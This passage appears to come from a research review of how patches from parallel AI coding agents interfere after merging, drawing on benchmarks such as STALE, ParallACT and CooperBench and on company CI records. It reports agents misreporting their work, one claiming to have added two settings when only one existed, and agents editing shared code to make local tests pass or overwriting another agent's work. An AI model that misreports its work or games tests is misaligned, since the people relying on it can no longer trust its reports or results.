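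They tried it on three kinds of task, with very different results:

| Tasks | Runs with interference |
|---|---|
| Small synthetic programs in which one patch changes helper functions that the other uses | One failure for each helper renamed or given an extra argument |
| 417 pairs of merged pull requests from Django | 1 of 834 (0.1%) |
| Tasks built around 12 of Django's own helper functions | 105 of 108 (97%) |

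### What counts as interference

For each pair of patches, STALE has one combined set of tests, which the agents cannot see. It runs the whole set on patch A alone, on patch B alone and on the merged code. If Git merged the patches cleanly, a failure counts as interference when it occurs on the merged code but with neither patch alone.

In the earlier price cache example, suppose that agent A adds the cache and also makes an unrelated mistake, so that the code stops rounding prices to the cent. Agent B adds the bulk update and also speeds up an existing nightly import by making it write straight to the database instead of calling the old update function.

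| Test | A alone | B alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a price, run the nightly import, read it again | pass | pass | fail |
| Check that prices are rounded | fail | pass | fail |
| Read a price, run a bulk update, read it again | fail | pass | fail |

The first failure is interference, because only the merged program has both a cache and an import that bypasses it. A's patch causes the second failure on its own, so that failure is not interference.

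The third, the stale price, is harder to classify. It is a real conflict, but its test also fails on A alone because A's copy has no bulk update to call, so the rule, read literally, would discard it. For a test of a new function, the merged result therefore has to be compared with the result on the patch that adds the function. Xia and colleagues' counts for the 12 Django helpers fit this reading, since the patch with the new function passes alone, merges cleanly, and fails once the other change is present. A study that applied the literal rule to every test would detect old features broken by a merge but could miss broken new ones.

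Random test failures can also look like interference. A test that fails at random once in a hundred runs has about a 1% chance of passing on both patches and then failing on the merged code. In 834 runs, one such test would produce about eight false signs of interference. Xia and colleagues found only one sign of interference, real or false, in the reviewed pairs, so random failures can't have been a large problem there.

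### How mismatched tests create false interference

Xia and colleagues corrected the figure to 1 in 834 after finding that they had graded single patches and merged code with different sets of tests, which made some ordinary mistakes look like interference.

The rounding mistake shows how this happens. Suppose the rounding test belongs to the set for B's task. A's patch and B's patch each pass when tested only with their own task's tests, but the merged code is tested with both sets and fails the rounding test. A's patch was wrong from the start, but the failure looks like a clash between two correct patches because nobody had run the rounding test on A's patch before the merge.

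Other studies could make the same mistake if they run each patch against only its own tests and then run the merged code against both sets. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) records an "integration failure" when both patches pass their own tests but no way of combining them passes the joint tests. A pair would also get this label if one patch alone broke something that only the other task's tests check. This probably matters little for silent failures, because Git reported a conflict in 98% of the cases with this label. Most of these conflicts were textual, and STALE does not count textual conflicts.

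*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two agents one feature each and counts a success if the merged code passes the tests for both. This is a sensible measure of teamwork, but the failure rate doesn't isolate interference, because it also includes cases where an agent got its own feature wrong. If each agent has a 70% chance of getting its feature right, and the chances are independent, both features work only 49% of the time even if combining them never breaks anything.

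The issue also affects replays of human merges. Schesch and colleagues required both parents to pass their tests, which removes merges already known to be broken. But each parent has its own version of the test suite, and the merged code has tests from both. In the Pebble merge that Shen and colleagues found, one branch's new tests expected the old type of error. Those tests would also have failed on the other branch alone, so the failure would not count as interference under STALE's rule. Some of the 157 incorrect merges in Schesch and colleagues' data could be of this kind.

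The two developers in the Pebble case disagreed about what the program should do, so the case was more than a grading error. But they could have discovered the disagreement without merging anything, by exchanging tests. By contrast, the stale price after a nightly import shows up only when the patches are run together, because the same test passes on each patch alone.

### Tasks built to collide

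STALE's synthetic programs isolate one cause of failure. A typical program has four helper functions that each put brackets around a value. One agent's patch has to add four new functions that call these helpers. The other patch renames some of the helpers without changing what they return. Xia and colleagues vary how many helpers are renamed, which gives them a scale of how out of date the first agent's information is.

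When the changes were renames or added arguments, the number of failures equalled the number of changed helpers. This follows almost directly from the design, because each new function depends on one helper. The experiment also shows that agents do call the existing helpers, as the design assumes. Calling a helper exposes an agent's code to other people's changes. An agent could have avoided this by writing its own bracket code, but most reviewers would consider that worse programming.

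To check whether this also happened with real helpers, Xia and colleagues chose 12 functions from Django's modules for text, HTML, web requests and encoding. In each run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a new function that used one of these helpers, while a script, not an agent, changed the helper in one of three ways. They ran each combination of helper and change three times, for a total of 108 runs.

In one task, the helper is phone2numeric, which converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The script renames it to phone_to_numeric. The agent has to write a function that removes spaces and hyphens from a number and then converts it. The agent works from the old code and calls phone2numeric, so its function works alone but crashes after a clean merge.

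All three changes have close relatives among the build conflicts that Da Silva and colleagues found in Java projects:

| Change to the helper | Why the new code fails | Share of the Java build conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rename it | It calls a name that is gone | 66% (missing names) |
| Add a required argument | It makes the call without that argument | 11% (changed parameters) |
| Return an object that contains the text, instead of the text | It treats the object as text | 7% (mismatched types) |

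So the constructed tasks represent a common and fairly visible kind of clash. In Java, the compiler would normally report all three, and in Python a single test that calls the new function is enough to reveal them. None of the three resembles the stale price, where every call succeeds and the answer is wrong only after a particular sequence. The 97% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would produce conflicts like the stale price.

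A more capable model would not have done much better in these runs, because the agent had no information about the rename and was right to call the function that existed in its copy of the code. The rate depends mostly on what the script did. Someone changing a widely used function might have kept the old name working alongside the new one, which would have prevented the failure.

### What a message about the change repaired

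Xia and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a message telling the agent about the other change, for example that wrap1 had been renamed to bracket1. The message cut failures by 98% on the synthetic programs. On the 12 Django helpers, 89 of 108 runs (82%) produced working merged code.

The 19 unsuccessful runs were spread unevenly across types of change and helpers. All 36 runs with a changed return type succeeded, as did most renames. Required arguments caused the most trouble, because the agent sometimes edited the helper's definition, which the script had also edited, and Git reported a textual conflict. Success ranged from three of nine runs for urlencode, which formats data for web addresses, to nine of nine for five other helpers.

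The agent may have edited the helper to get its own tests to pass. It had been told about the new argument, but its copy of the code still contained the old helper, which would reject a call with an extra argument. Code written for the merged program would therefore have failed those tests. Editing the helper makes them pass locally but causes a conflict later. CI that tests each branch by itself would create the same incentive, because it would reject the patch that works after merging and accept the one that conflicts. Giving the agent the changed code, not just a description of it, removes this problem.

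Among the runs that merged cleanly, 93% worked, so about 12 of the 19 unsuccessful runs failed visibly, with a textual conflict, and about seven failed silently, merging cleanly but not working. Without the message, 105 runs had failed silently.

These results are close to the best a message could achieve. The benchmark generated the message from the finished edit, so it was complete, correct and on time, and it was about the one function that mattered. Agents that message each other while they work have to describe plans that may change and guess what the other needs to know.

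### Why reviewed pull requests rarely clashed

For the remaining set of tasks, Xia and colleagues collected 417 pairs of merged pull requests from Django's history. Agents wrote new patches for these tasks, with about two runs for each pair. Across all the pairs, one run showed interference.

With one affected pair out of 417, a 95% confidence interval for the share of such pairs runs from almost zero to about 1.3%. Even the upper end is far below 97%. Both results can be correct because they answer different questions. The chance that two changes clash in this way is the product of two numbers:

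chance of a clash = (share of pairs in which one change breaks something the other newly relies on) × (chance that the merged code then fails).

In the tasks with Django helpers, the script set the first number to 1, so the experiment measured the second, which was about 0.97. Among the reviewed pairs, the first number was already close to zero. The project's history consists mostly of changes that somebody made compatible before they were merged.

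This can happen at several points. If a branch stops working after an update from the main branch, its developer will repair it before merging, so the published version contains the repair. A pull request that cannot be reconciled with the rest of the project may be closed and never enter a sample of merged ones. Reviewers also intervene, and according to Django's *Committing code*, the people who merge pull requests may bring a commit up to standard themselves and can run test builds that do not start automatically, such as those for the Oracle database.

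In one historical pair, one pull request changed the arguments of a method called as_sql, and the other added a method that calls it. The constructed tasks have the same kind of dependency, but this change to as_sql was additive, so existing calls continued to work. An agent given the same task will probably make a similar change.

Many of the pairs may not have been written in parallel. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, and in the 12 historical pairs that served as models for the constructed tasks, the two numbers are between 201 and 2,775 apart. Some may still have overlapped, because a pull request can stay open for a long time. But in many cases the second author probably started from code that already contained the first change, and chose a task that made sense with it.

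*BulkPR-Bench* deals with the same limitation by using 581 new pull requests written for 18 real projects. A project's history would include only the combinations that maintainers tried. Within each group of related requests, the researchers ran every subset, including each request alone, and checked that the code failed exactly where they expected. This makes the labels reliable and covers failures that need three or more changes, which STALE's pairs cannot show. But the researchers chose the mix of conflicts, so the benchmark does not estimate how common conflicts are either.

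A team with parallel agents needs to know the first number in the formula for its own work before review, which is the share of pairs that contain a broken dependency of this kind. If one pair in 200 contained one, about 0.5% of pairs would fail, and if one in ten did, nearly 10% would. STALE is consistent with either rate. Xia and colleagues say that estimating the rate would require records of parallel agent work from before review.

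### Later evidence from work that nobody had reviewed

No published study has applied STALE's comparison to such records. Two later studies examined the unreviewed work of parallel agents, but neither tested each agent's patch separately.

The larger one, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran three coding products on 354 tasks with parallel subagents enabled. Annotators read all 1,062 records and found 804 coordination failures. Only five came from agents building related parts without agreeing on how they should fit together. In one of these, a subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run had nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the two parts.

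By comparison, 213 of the failures were concurrent writes, such as one agent overwriting another's file. The setting favours concurrent writes over mismatched interfaces, so these counts don't show that mismatched interfaces are a minor problem. The subagents worked for one main agent, which knew the whole task and could tell them which interfaces to use. They also often shared a directory, where they could easily overwrite each other's files but could also see what the others had written. Agents working for different people in separate worktrees don't run this risk of overwriting, but they also lack this information about interfaces and each other's code. The annotators also labelled only the coordination failures they could recognise in the records, so they probably missed conflicts that no test or agent noticed.

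Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tracked test results as agents rebuilt whole programs over many hours. Passing tests began to fail mainly when an agent edited code that every input goes through, usually by adding an error check that was too strict. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 breaks they could explain in runs with subagents, and 15 of 27 in runs with a single agent. Single agents therefore cause this damage too, although it was more frequent and more severe with subagents. Two of 30 long runs with subagents ended with a program that did not build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs. With so few cases, a split like this would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

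In 14 of the 15 cases with subagents, the agent missed the break despite running its own tests after the edit, because none of those tests used an input that the edit now rejected. For example, while rebuilding a compiler, one agent added a check that rejected any text followed by a line break, which occurs in every import line. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs. An agent's own tests cover what it was thinking about when it made the change, so a comparison like STALE's would have the same weakness if it relied on tests the agents had written. This is a good reason to keep a separate set of tests.

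Studies of agents' pull requests on GitHub have not tested the same patches alone and together. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, published a month after STALE, still checks only whether Git can merge the text. That check took a median of 0.02 seconds, far less time than building and testing the code would take. Its sample of overlapping pull requests includes 548 pairs that merged cleanly. Testing each patch alone and then the merged code would take 1,644 test runs, plus repeats for unreliable tests. If the true interference rate were 1%, five or six of these pairs would fail, and at 10% about 55 would.

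## Experiments with two agents given separate tasks in one codebase

In STALE's experiments with Django's helpers, a script made one of the two changes, so only one side could react to the other. Other experiments give each of two agents a task in its own copy of the same code, then merge their changes and run tests for both tasks. These experiments vary what the agents know about each other and whether they can exchange messages. For comparison, a single agent does both tasks. If it succeeds where two agents fail, the tasks are compatible and dividing them caused the failure.

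The most detailed of these experiments uses ParallACT, a set of 155 task pairs that Mediratta and colleagues built from 11 open-source projects. One task in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks. The other is a request that a different developer could plausibly have made. The researchers wrote 27 of these requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other 128, which the researchers checked by hand.

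### Tasks that collide and tasks that depend on each other

In 85 of the pairs, which the researchers call contradictory, both tasks require edits to the same piece of code. Despite the name, one program can always satisfy both tasks. For example, Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, has a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. Task A is to make the function apply the same rules under Python 2 and Python 3. Task B is to add an option to also accept names with dots, such as foo.bar. The obvious solution to A rewrites the body of the function, while the obvious solution to B adds a few lines to the old body. A joint solution has to combine B's option with A's new rules.

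The other 70 pairs are complementary, meaning one change produces something the other uses. For example, Vuls, a security scanner, gives each network device a standard name and looks that name up in databases of known vulnerabilities. Task A is to recognise FortiSwitch devices and output their hardware name. Task B is to work out the right software names from the hardware name. Neither is much use for a FortiSwitch without the other, and B's code has to look for exactly the name that A's code produces.

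Mediratta and colleagues ran reference solutions to make sure that each pair was sound. A contradictory pair had to meet five conditions:

1. The original code fails the tests for both tasks.
2. Each reference solution passes its own tests when applied alone.
3. Applying one solution after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging the two solutions with Git also fails them.
5. A solution written for both tasks together passes them.

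A complementary pair had to meet two. Each reference solution alone fails a joint test, and the two together pass it.

Two agents given a contradictory pair of tasks will fail if each writes the reference solution to its own task and their changes are simply applied together or merged with Git. ParallACT therefore measures how well agents handle collisions, not how often collisions happen, as the researchers acknowledge. The reference solutions for a complementary pair do fit together, so two agents can succeed without knowing about each other if they happen to make the same choices.

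### Working alone, in turn and in parallel

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. Three open-weight models (from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families) attempted all 155, each in two agent programs. The table shows the share of pairs whose final code passed. Costs are for Opus, relative to one agent doing both tasks, with each kind of token weighted by its approximate price.

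| How the agents worked | Contradictory, Opus | Cost | Complementary, Opus | Cost | Contradictory, open models | Complementary, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 | 60% | 72% |
| One agent directing two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 | 46% | 59% |
| In turn: A, then B | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 | 60% | 71% |
| In turn: A, B, A, B | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 | 52% | 70% |
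| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 | 19% | 53% |
| In parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 | 19% | 58% |
| In parallel, with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 | 24% | 66% |
| In parallel, with messages at set points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 | 27% | 64% |
| In parallel, with messages and the other's task | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 | 48% | 71% |

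Two Opus agents unaware of each other succeeded on 8 of the 50 contradictory pairs, compared with 31 for a single agent. On the 35 complementary pairs, they succeeded on 20, compared with 30. Telling the Opus agents that another agent was working made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because they weren't told what the other agent was changing.

Poor coding on the individual tasks explains little of the gap on contradictory pairs. In a further experiment, each parallel agent could run the hidden tests for its own task while it worked. Each agent's change then passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the merged code passed for only 38% of pairs. A single agent with both tasks and both sets of tests succeeded on 98% of pairs. Nearly all the parallel agents' failures therefore came from combining two changes that worked alone.

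Taking turns recovered much of the loss and used about as many tokens as working in parallel. In the Ansible example, the second agent added its option to the already rewritten function. A second round of turns raised Opus's cost by 59% on contradictory pairs and 33% on complementary ones, without a clear benefit. The open models solved 60% of contradictory pairs when A went first but 46% when B did. In pairs like the Ansible one, adding an option to a rewritten function is probably easier than rewriting a function without losing the option.

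Taking turns makes the second agent wait, and Mediratta and colleagues consider it infeasible for hundreds of agents in one codebase. But only changes that depend on each other need an order. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes working out that order before the agents start. Each task comes with a list of the code it will touch. Agents working on separate code run at the same time, and a change to an interface is merged before the changes that use that interface. This helps only if the lists are accurate and the agents keep to them.

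When agents take turns, the second agent can also delete the first one's work, and Git reports no conflict because there is no merge. In 23% of handovers on contradictory pairs, the second agent removed at least half the lines that the first had added. The first task passed in 37% of runs with this kind of overwriting, compared with 73% of runs without it.

Showing the second agent the edit history raised the share of handovers with an overwrite from 15% to 30%. Agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake, because they said only that another agent had worked there before and that the new one should continue from the current state, without mentioning that the earlier agent had a different task. In a real project, the first change would usually come with its own tests, which could reveal the loss, but the agents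 here could not see the tests for the other task.

### Failures that Git reports and failures that it misses

The researchers read every failed parallel run by Opus. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, both changes passed their own tests but no way of combining them passed the joint tests. Git reported a conflict in 98% of these cases. In the remaining 42%, at least one agent got its own task wrong.

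Collisions in the same piece of code are therefore usually easy to detect. ParallACT still counts an unresolved conflict as a failure, because the agents get no further chance to fix it. This is reasonable for measuring how well agents coordinate without help, but a success rate of 16% does not mean that the other 84% of pairs would have put broken code into the main branch.

Complementary pairs fail differently, with 53% of their failures occurring after a clean merge because the agents had assumed different names, function inputs or outputs, or data structures, such as a list where the other agent expected a dictionary. If the same share applied to the unaware agents, who failed on 15 of 35 pairs, about 8 pairs (23%) would have failed after a clean merge. That rate is far above the 5.4% found in replays of merges by human developers, but the researchers here chose tasks because they needed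 a shared interface.

The researchers found these failures because they had written a joint test. In the Vuls example, A's test checks that a FortiSwitch gets the right hardware name, and B's test checks that an unrecognised device gets no software name. Both tests could pass even if the two changes used different names for the same device. Vuls is written in Go, whose compiler would report a call to a missing function but not a mismatch between two pieces of text.

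When two Opus agents attempted that pair without knowing about each other, the failure happened to be visible because Git reported a conflict. B's agent had no FortiSwitch hardware name to read, so it wrote code to produce one, and its edits overlapped with A's. Keeping both edits would have listed the hardware twice. Knowing about each other was enough for the Opus agents to get this pair right.

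### What agents agreed and what they delivered

Earlier in 2026, Khatua and colleagues tested agents that knew about each other and could talk throughout. Their benchmark, CooperBench, contains 652 pairs of features from 12 open-source libraries. The features in each pair are compatible, since the researchers wrote solutions that implement both, but the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of pairs. The researchers report that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent given both features. In their detailed counts, the rates for pairs are slightly higher, at 28% for GPT-5 and 26% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 48% and 47% for single agents.

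Messages between GPT-5 agents reduced textual conflicts, but the merged code worked no more often after attempts to resolve those conflicts. After an ordinary Git merge, 13.9% of pairs passed when the agents could not communicate and 20.4% passed when they could. If the merged code didn't pass, the evaluation tried keeping both sides of each conflict, and then tried a small model trained to resolve conflicts. After these steps, 27.9% of pairs passed with or without messages. The messages seem to have mostly prevented conflicts that simple software could have resolved.

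The content of the messages helps explain this. The instructions told agents to avoid overlapping edits by agreeing on exact line ranges, and the agents talked mostly about line numbers. In one case, two agents were extending a function that groups items in the template library Jinja. One was adding an option for case-sensitive grouping, which was supposed to be off by default, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines to edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options, but it reported that case sensitivity was on by default. The first agent didn't object, and the pair failed.

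Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. Another 32% involved broken commitments, and the remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. In one broken commitment, an agent promised to add two new settings to a class and later reported that it had added both. The merged code had only one, and the tests crashed when they tried to use the other. The agent's partner couldn't check the report because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

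One response is to make agents show the promised code, for instance by pasting the function's new header into a message. Another is to have software enforce their agreements. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a team of agents turn recurring problems into rules, such as requiring a second agent to review any interface change, and then gave those rules to new agents on a new project. The new agents scored 25.4% for correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

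The Opus 4.8 agents in ParallACT communicated more purposefully than those in CooperBench. On contradictory pairs, they discussed the relevant code in 88% of conversations and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. On complementary pairs, the figures were 76% and 74%. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often tried to keep these agreements but failed.

Timing was one reason. Agents usually sent messages early but checked for them mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

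Agreement also did not stop both agents from editing the same lines. Of the contradictory runs in which agents had agreed on something concrete, 61% still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into their own copies, but Git reported a conflict because they used different variable names, quotation marks or import order. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code.

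Agents did much better when they also received the full text of each other's task. Opus then succeeded on 56% of contradictory pairs and 83% of complementary ones, close to the results for a single agent. On contradictory pairs, the agents assigned the contested code to one of them in 85% of conversations, and merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with such an assignment passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those without. However, in 15% of runs one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew.

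Seeing the other task may not have caused the improvement, because this setting differed from ordinary messaging in two other ways. Its instructions also told agents that somebody would merge their changes and that both tasks had to work afterwards, and gave them a command for waiting up to 90 seconds for a reply. A team could easily provide all three, but on contradictory pairs this setting cost 2.74 times as much as one agent doing everything.

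When agents weren't shown each other's tasks, the best result came from combining messages at set points with a separate inbox for each agent instead of a shared file. Opus solved 32% of contradictory pairs this way and 77% of complementary ones. The result on contradictory pairs was significantly better than when the agents worked unaware of each other (p = 0.04), but the researchers tried four versions of messaging, so the best one's result may be partly due to luck.

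### Who combines the two changes

ParallACT's results for parallel agents already include automatic help with merging. ParallACT combined each pair of changes in three ways: applying both sets of edits, merging with Git, and having a small model resolve any conflicts. It counted the pair as a success if any of the three results passed the tests. A team could choose the best merge this way only if it already had tests for both tasks together.

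Automatic resolution added little for unaware Opus agents, whose success rate on contradictory pairs rose from 14% with Git alone to 16%. The open models' success rate rose from 9% to 19%. But the model that resolved conflicts has only half a billion parameters, and Khatua and colleagues trained it to handle trivial conflicts. Its input includes the conflicting lines and five lines on either side, but not the two tasks. Its results don't show how well a capable agent would combine the changes.

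*The Specification Gap* tested a more capable merging agent. The study divided the methods of 51 small Python classes between two Claude Sonnet 4 agents that could not communicate. To provoke mismatches, it told one agent always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries. The agents worked from four versions of the specification, each with less detail than the last. The figures below are the average share of tests passed, so a class that only partly works gets partial credit.

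| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 points |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 points |
| Short descriptions that name no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 points |
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 points |

The two agents' score fell by more than half as the specification became less detailed. However, the single agent lost almost as many points, presumably because the tests still checked for details that the specification no longer included. The gap between one agent and two stayed at around 30 points, so the lack of detail does not explain it.

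Part of the gap arose because the single agent could see the code that creates the class's data structures and the two agents could not. When all the agents could see it, the average gap shrank to about 16 points. That figure still doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because only the two agents were instructed to use incompatible structures. The paper argues that such instructions stand in for the habits agents pick up from different prompts or training. That is plausible, but the size of the effect still depends on how strongly the experimenter pushed the agents toward different structures.

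In the second part of the study, a third agent combined code that the two had written from the thinnest specification:

| What the merging agent received besides the code | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| The thinnest specification | 52.7% |
| The thinnest specification and a conflict report | 52.7% |
| The full specification | 88.9% |
| The full specification and a conflict report | 82.3% |

The conflict report listed mismatches that a program had found by comparing the structure of the two agents' code. The report didn't help, probably because the merging agent could already see both pieces of code. The agent still didn't know which data structure the class was supposed to use. The complete messages that Xia and colleagues gave their agents included this kind of information, and most of those runs produced working code.

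Giving the merging agent the full specification raised the score to 88.3%, the same as a single agent working from that specification. But the classes were so small that the merging agent could have ignored the other two agents' work and rewritten the whole class from the specification. The result supports giving the full requirements to whoever does the merging, but it doesn't show that dividing the work was worthwhile.

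The report might still be useful as a warning, but the classes it flagged did only somewhat worse than the classes overall. With the thinnest specification, 97% of flagged classes failed at least half their tests, compared with 84% of all classes. With the fullest specification, the figures were 43% and 35%.

### Results with newer models

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026), the project that maintains the benchmark, reran its task pairs with GPT-5.5 and several ways of organising the agents:

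| How the agents worked | Pairs passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both features | 362 of 652 | 56% |
| Two equal agents with a shared Git repository | 329 of 645 | 51% |
| A lead agent and a second agent | 390 of 636 | 61% |
| The same, with a simpler procedure | 403 of 651 | 62% |

The gap between one agent and two equal ones had shrunk from about 20 points with GPT-5 to 5 points. The newer model may not explain all of the change, because the agents could now also fetch each other's code. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compared three setups on 50 pairs. Two agents that could only exchange messages passed 13, two with a shared repository passed 28, and a single agent passed 24. Samples of this size are noisy. In another set of 50 runs, the two agents with a shared repository passed 25 and the single agent passed 27.

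The lead agent did better because it combined the work. It wrote one feature while the second agent wrote the other, then brought in the second agent's change, fitted it to its own and reran the tests. Textual conflicts occurred in 79% of these pairs, but most pairs still passed. This is close to taking turns, except that both features already exist when the second turn begins. Combining them typically took the lead agent another two minutes after the second agent had finished, about as long as the second agent's whole job. In a smaller comparison by CooperBench (2026), a lead-run team did only slightly better than a single agent, passing 29 of 50 pairs compared with 28.

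Sharing code created a new problem. In 32% of pairs with a shared repository, the two agents submitted identical changes, so Git found no conflict. According to CooperBench, the agents had kept fetching each other's work until both had the same feature and the other feature was lost. This can't be the full explanation, because 51% of pairs passed although only 13% merged cleanly from different changes. Many of the identical or conflicting changes must therefore have contained both features.

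Most of the failures were easy to notice. In 72% of failures with a shared repository and 87% with a lead agent, no test could run because the change did not apply or the program could not load. The benchmark's tests would miss any fault they don't cover.

Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs as broken, and reported that Relic passed 371 of the remaining 469, or 79.1%. A single GPT-5.5 agent had passed 362 of the full 652, or 56%. If the broken pairs are impossible to pass, that agent's rate on the other 469 was 77%, and most of Relic's apparent lead comes from the exclusions. On 47 pairs where both used the same model, Relic passed 28 and a single agent passed 26, a difference too small to mean much.

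Dividing the work does not have to cause failures on this scale. In the version of the CooperBench study presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models they tested failed about half the time when working together.

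### More than two agents

Nearly all these experiments use only two agents. The exception is a small test by Khatua and colleagues, in which two, three or four agents worked together on 46 tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Some of this fall was inevitable, because more features had to work. If two features both work 68.6% of the time, and they succeed or fail independently, each works about 83% of the time. Three would then all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The real rates were lower, which suggests that additional agents also interfered with each other. If every pair of agents had independently had a 68.6% chance of success, the rates would have been 32% for three agents and 10% for four. The real rates were higher than these, as one would expect if some of the failures had shared causes.

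The 46 tasks came from only three sets of features, all designed to overlap. In a large codebase, most pairs of agents on a team of thirty would have largely unrelated tasks, so these rates can't simply be extended to a team of that size.

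## Build-failure records from companies and the merge queues built to prevent them

Companies that merge hundreds of changes a day have records of how changes combine in ordinary work, not just in tasks that researchers chose because they overlap. Developers call a main branch green when its latest version builds and passes its tests, and red when it doesn't. It is easy to count how often a main branch turns red, but only some of those failures are semantic conflicts, in which two changes that each worked alone fail together. Others may come from a single faulty change that was merged because the company runs only some of its tests before merging. A flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code, may also have failed by chance.

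### Why a red main branch is weak evidence

Old test failures can far outnumber new ones. *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (2025) describes a company where a test that fails after a merge doesn't stop anyone from working. Some tests therefore stay broken permanently, and 58.3% of all test runs after merging failed. Only about 3% of runs gave a different result from the same test's previous run, so nearly all the failures were repeats.

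Flaky tests add to the number of failed builds. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) examined 691 projects that share a CI system in OpenStack, a family of open-source programs for running cloud services. In 378 of them (55%), builds had failed at random because of checks that were also flaky in other projects.

*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest counts, about 20,000 changes that broke a build or a test on Google's main branch in three months. Google merges tens of thousands of changes a day, so this is about 1% of changes or less. The count includes both clashes between individually correct changes and changes that fail a test by themselves, which can reach the main branch because Google skips some tests before merging to save machine time.

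Finding which change broke a test is also hard. Google's tool searches the versions between the last pass and the first failure, and reruns the test to allow for flakiness. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool identifies the correct change for 99.5% of broken tests, but that only 77% of the changes it identifies are actually at fault. The two figures differ because a change that is at fault often breaks many tests, so many correct results point to the same change, while the wrong results are spread over many changes that are not at fault.

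*ConE* (2021), a study at Microsoft, found that in all six repositories it examined, files with concurrent edits were more likely than other edited files to appear in later bug fixes. Parallel edits may have caused some of those bugs. But a file that many people need to edit is probably central and complicated, so it would attract more bug fixes anyway.

### Companies that counted clashes separately

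*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) measured conflicts between changes to Uber's Android and iOS apps over nine months. It examined changes that were waiting to merge at the same time and touched the same logical parts of the code. It counted a real conflict if the earlier changes worked together, the newest change worked by itself, and all of them together broke the main branch. This is close to Xia and colleagues' test for interference.

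With two such changes, the chance of a real conflict was 5%, and with 16 it was 40%. The 40% is the chance that the newest change conflicts with at least one of the other 15, so the formula for conflicts between any two changes in a batch doesn't apply. If the newest change had independently had a 5% chance of conflicting with each of the others, the result would have been 54%. The real risk grew more slowly, as one would expect if some conflicts have shared causes.

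The 5% rate applies only to Uber changes that touch the same parts of the code. It may also include some textual conflicts, since the researchers give these as an example of a conflict elsewhere in the paper. The rate is far above the 0.1% that Xia and colleagues found for pairs of reviewed Django pull requests. Part of the gap exists because Uber's figure covers only overlapping changes. Timing probably explains some of it too, because the Django changes had already had to work together and Uber's had not.

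Uber's other figures mix clashes with other failures. Changes between one and ten hours behind the main branch broke it 10–20% of the time, but some of those changes would have failed anyway. In one week before Uber introduced its merge queue, the iOS main branch was green only 52% of the time. That figure depends on how long failures took to fix as well as how many there were. One failure a day that took eleven and a half hours to fix would have had the same effect.

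Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, reports that semantic conflicts caused 7–10% of CI failures in Jira's repository before the team adopted a merge queue. Atlassian also counted three to five internal incidents a week from semantic conflicts. The team merges over 300 changes a day, so in a five-day week this is roughly one incident per 300 to 500 merges. The true conflict rate was probably higher, because developers may have fixed some conflicts without declaring an incident. Atlassian says failures from semantic conflicts fell almost to zero after the team adopted the queue. Atlassian sells this queue and does not explain how it classified the failures.

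Plaid, a financial technology company, had a similar problem. Chepanov and Dashevskii (2026), in *Build less, merge faster*, report that its main branch failed several times a month in early 2025, and that a large portion of the failures came from pairs of changes that had each passed CI. Plaid was merging about 700 commits a week, so even ten failures a month would have been one per 300 commits, but each took hours to repair. To reduce the risk, Plaid's CI already merged the latest main branch into each pull request before testing it, and developers had to update any pull request that was more than two days behind.

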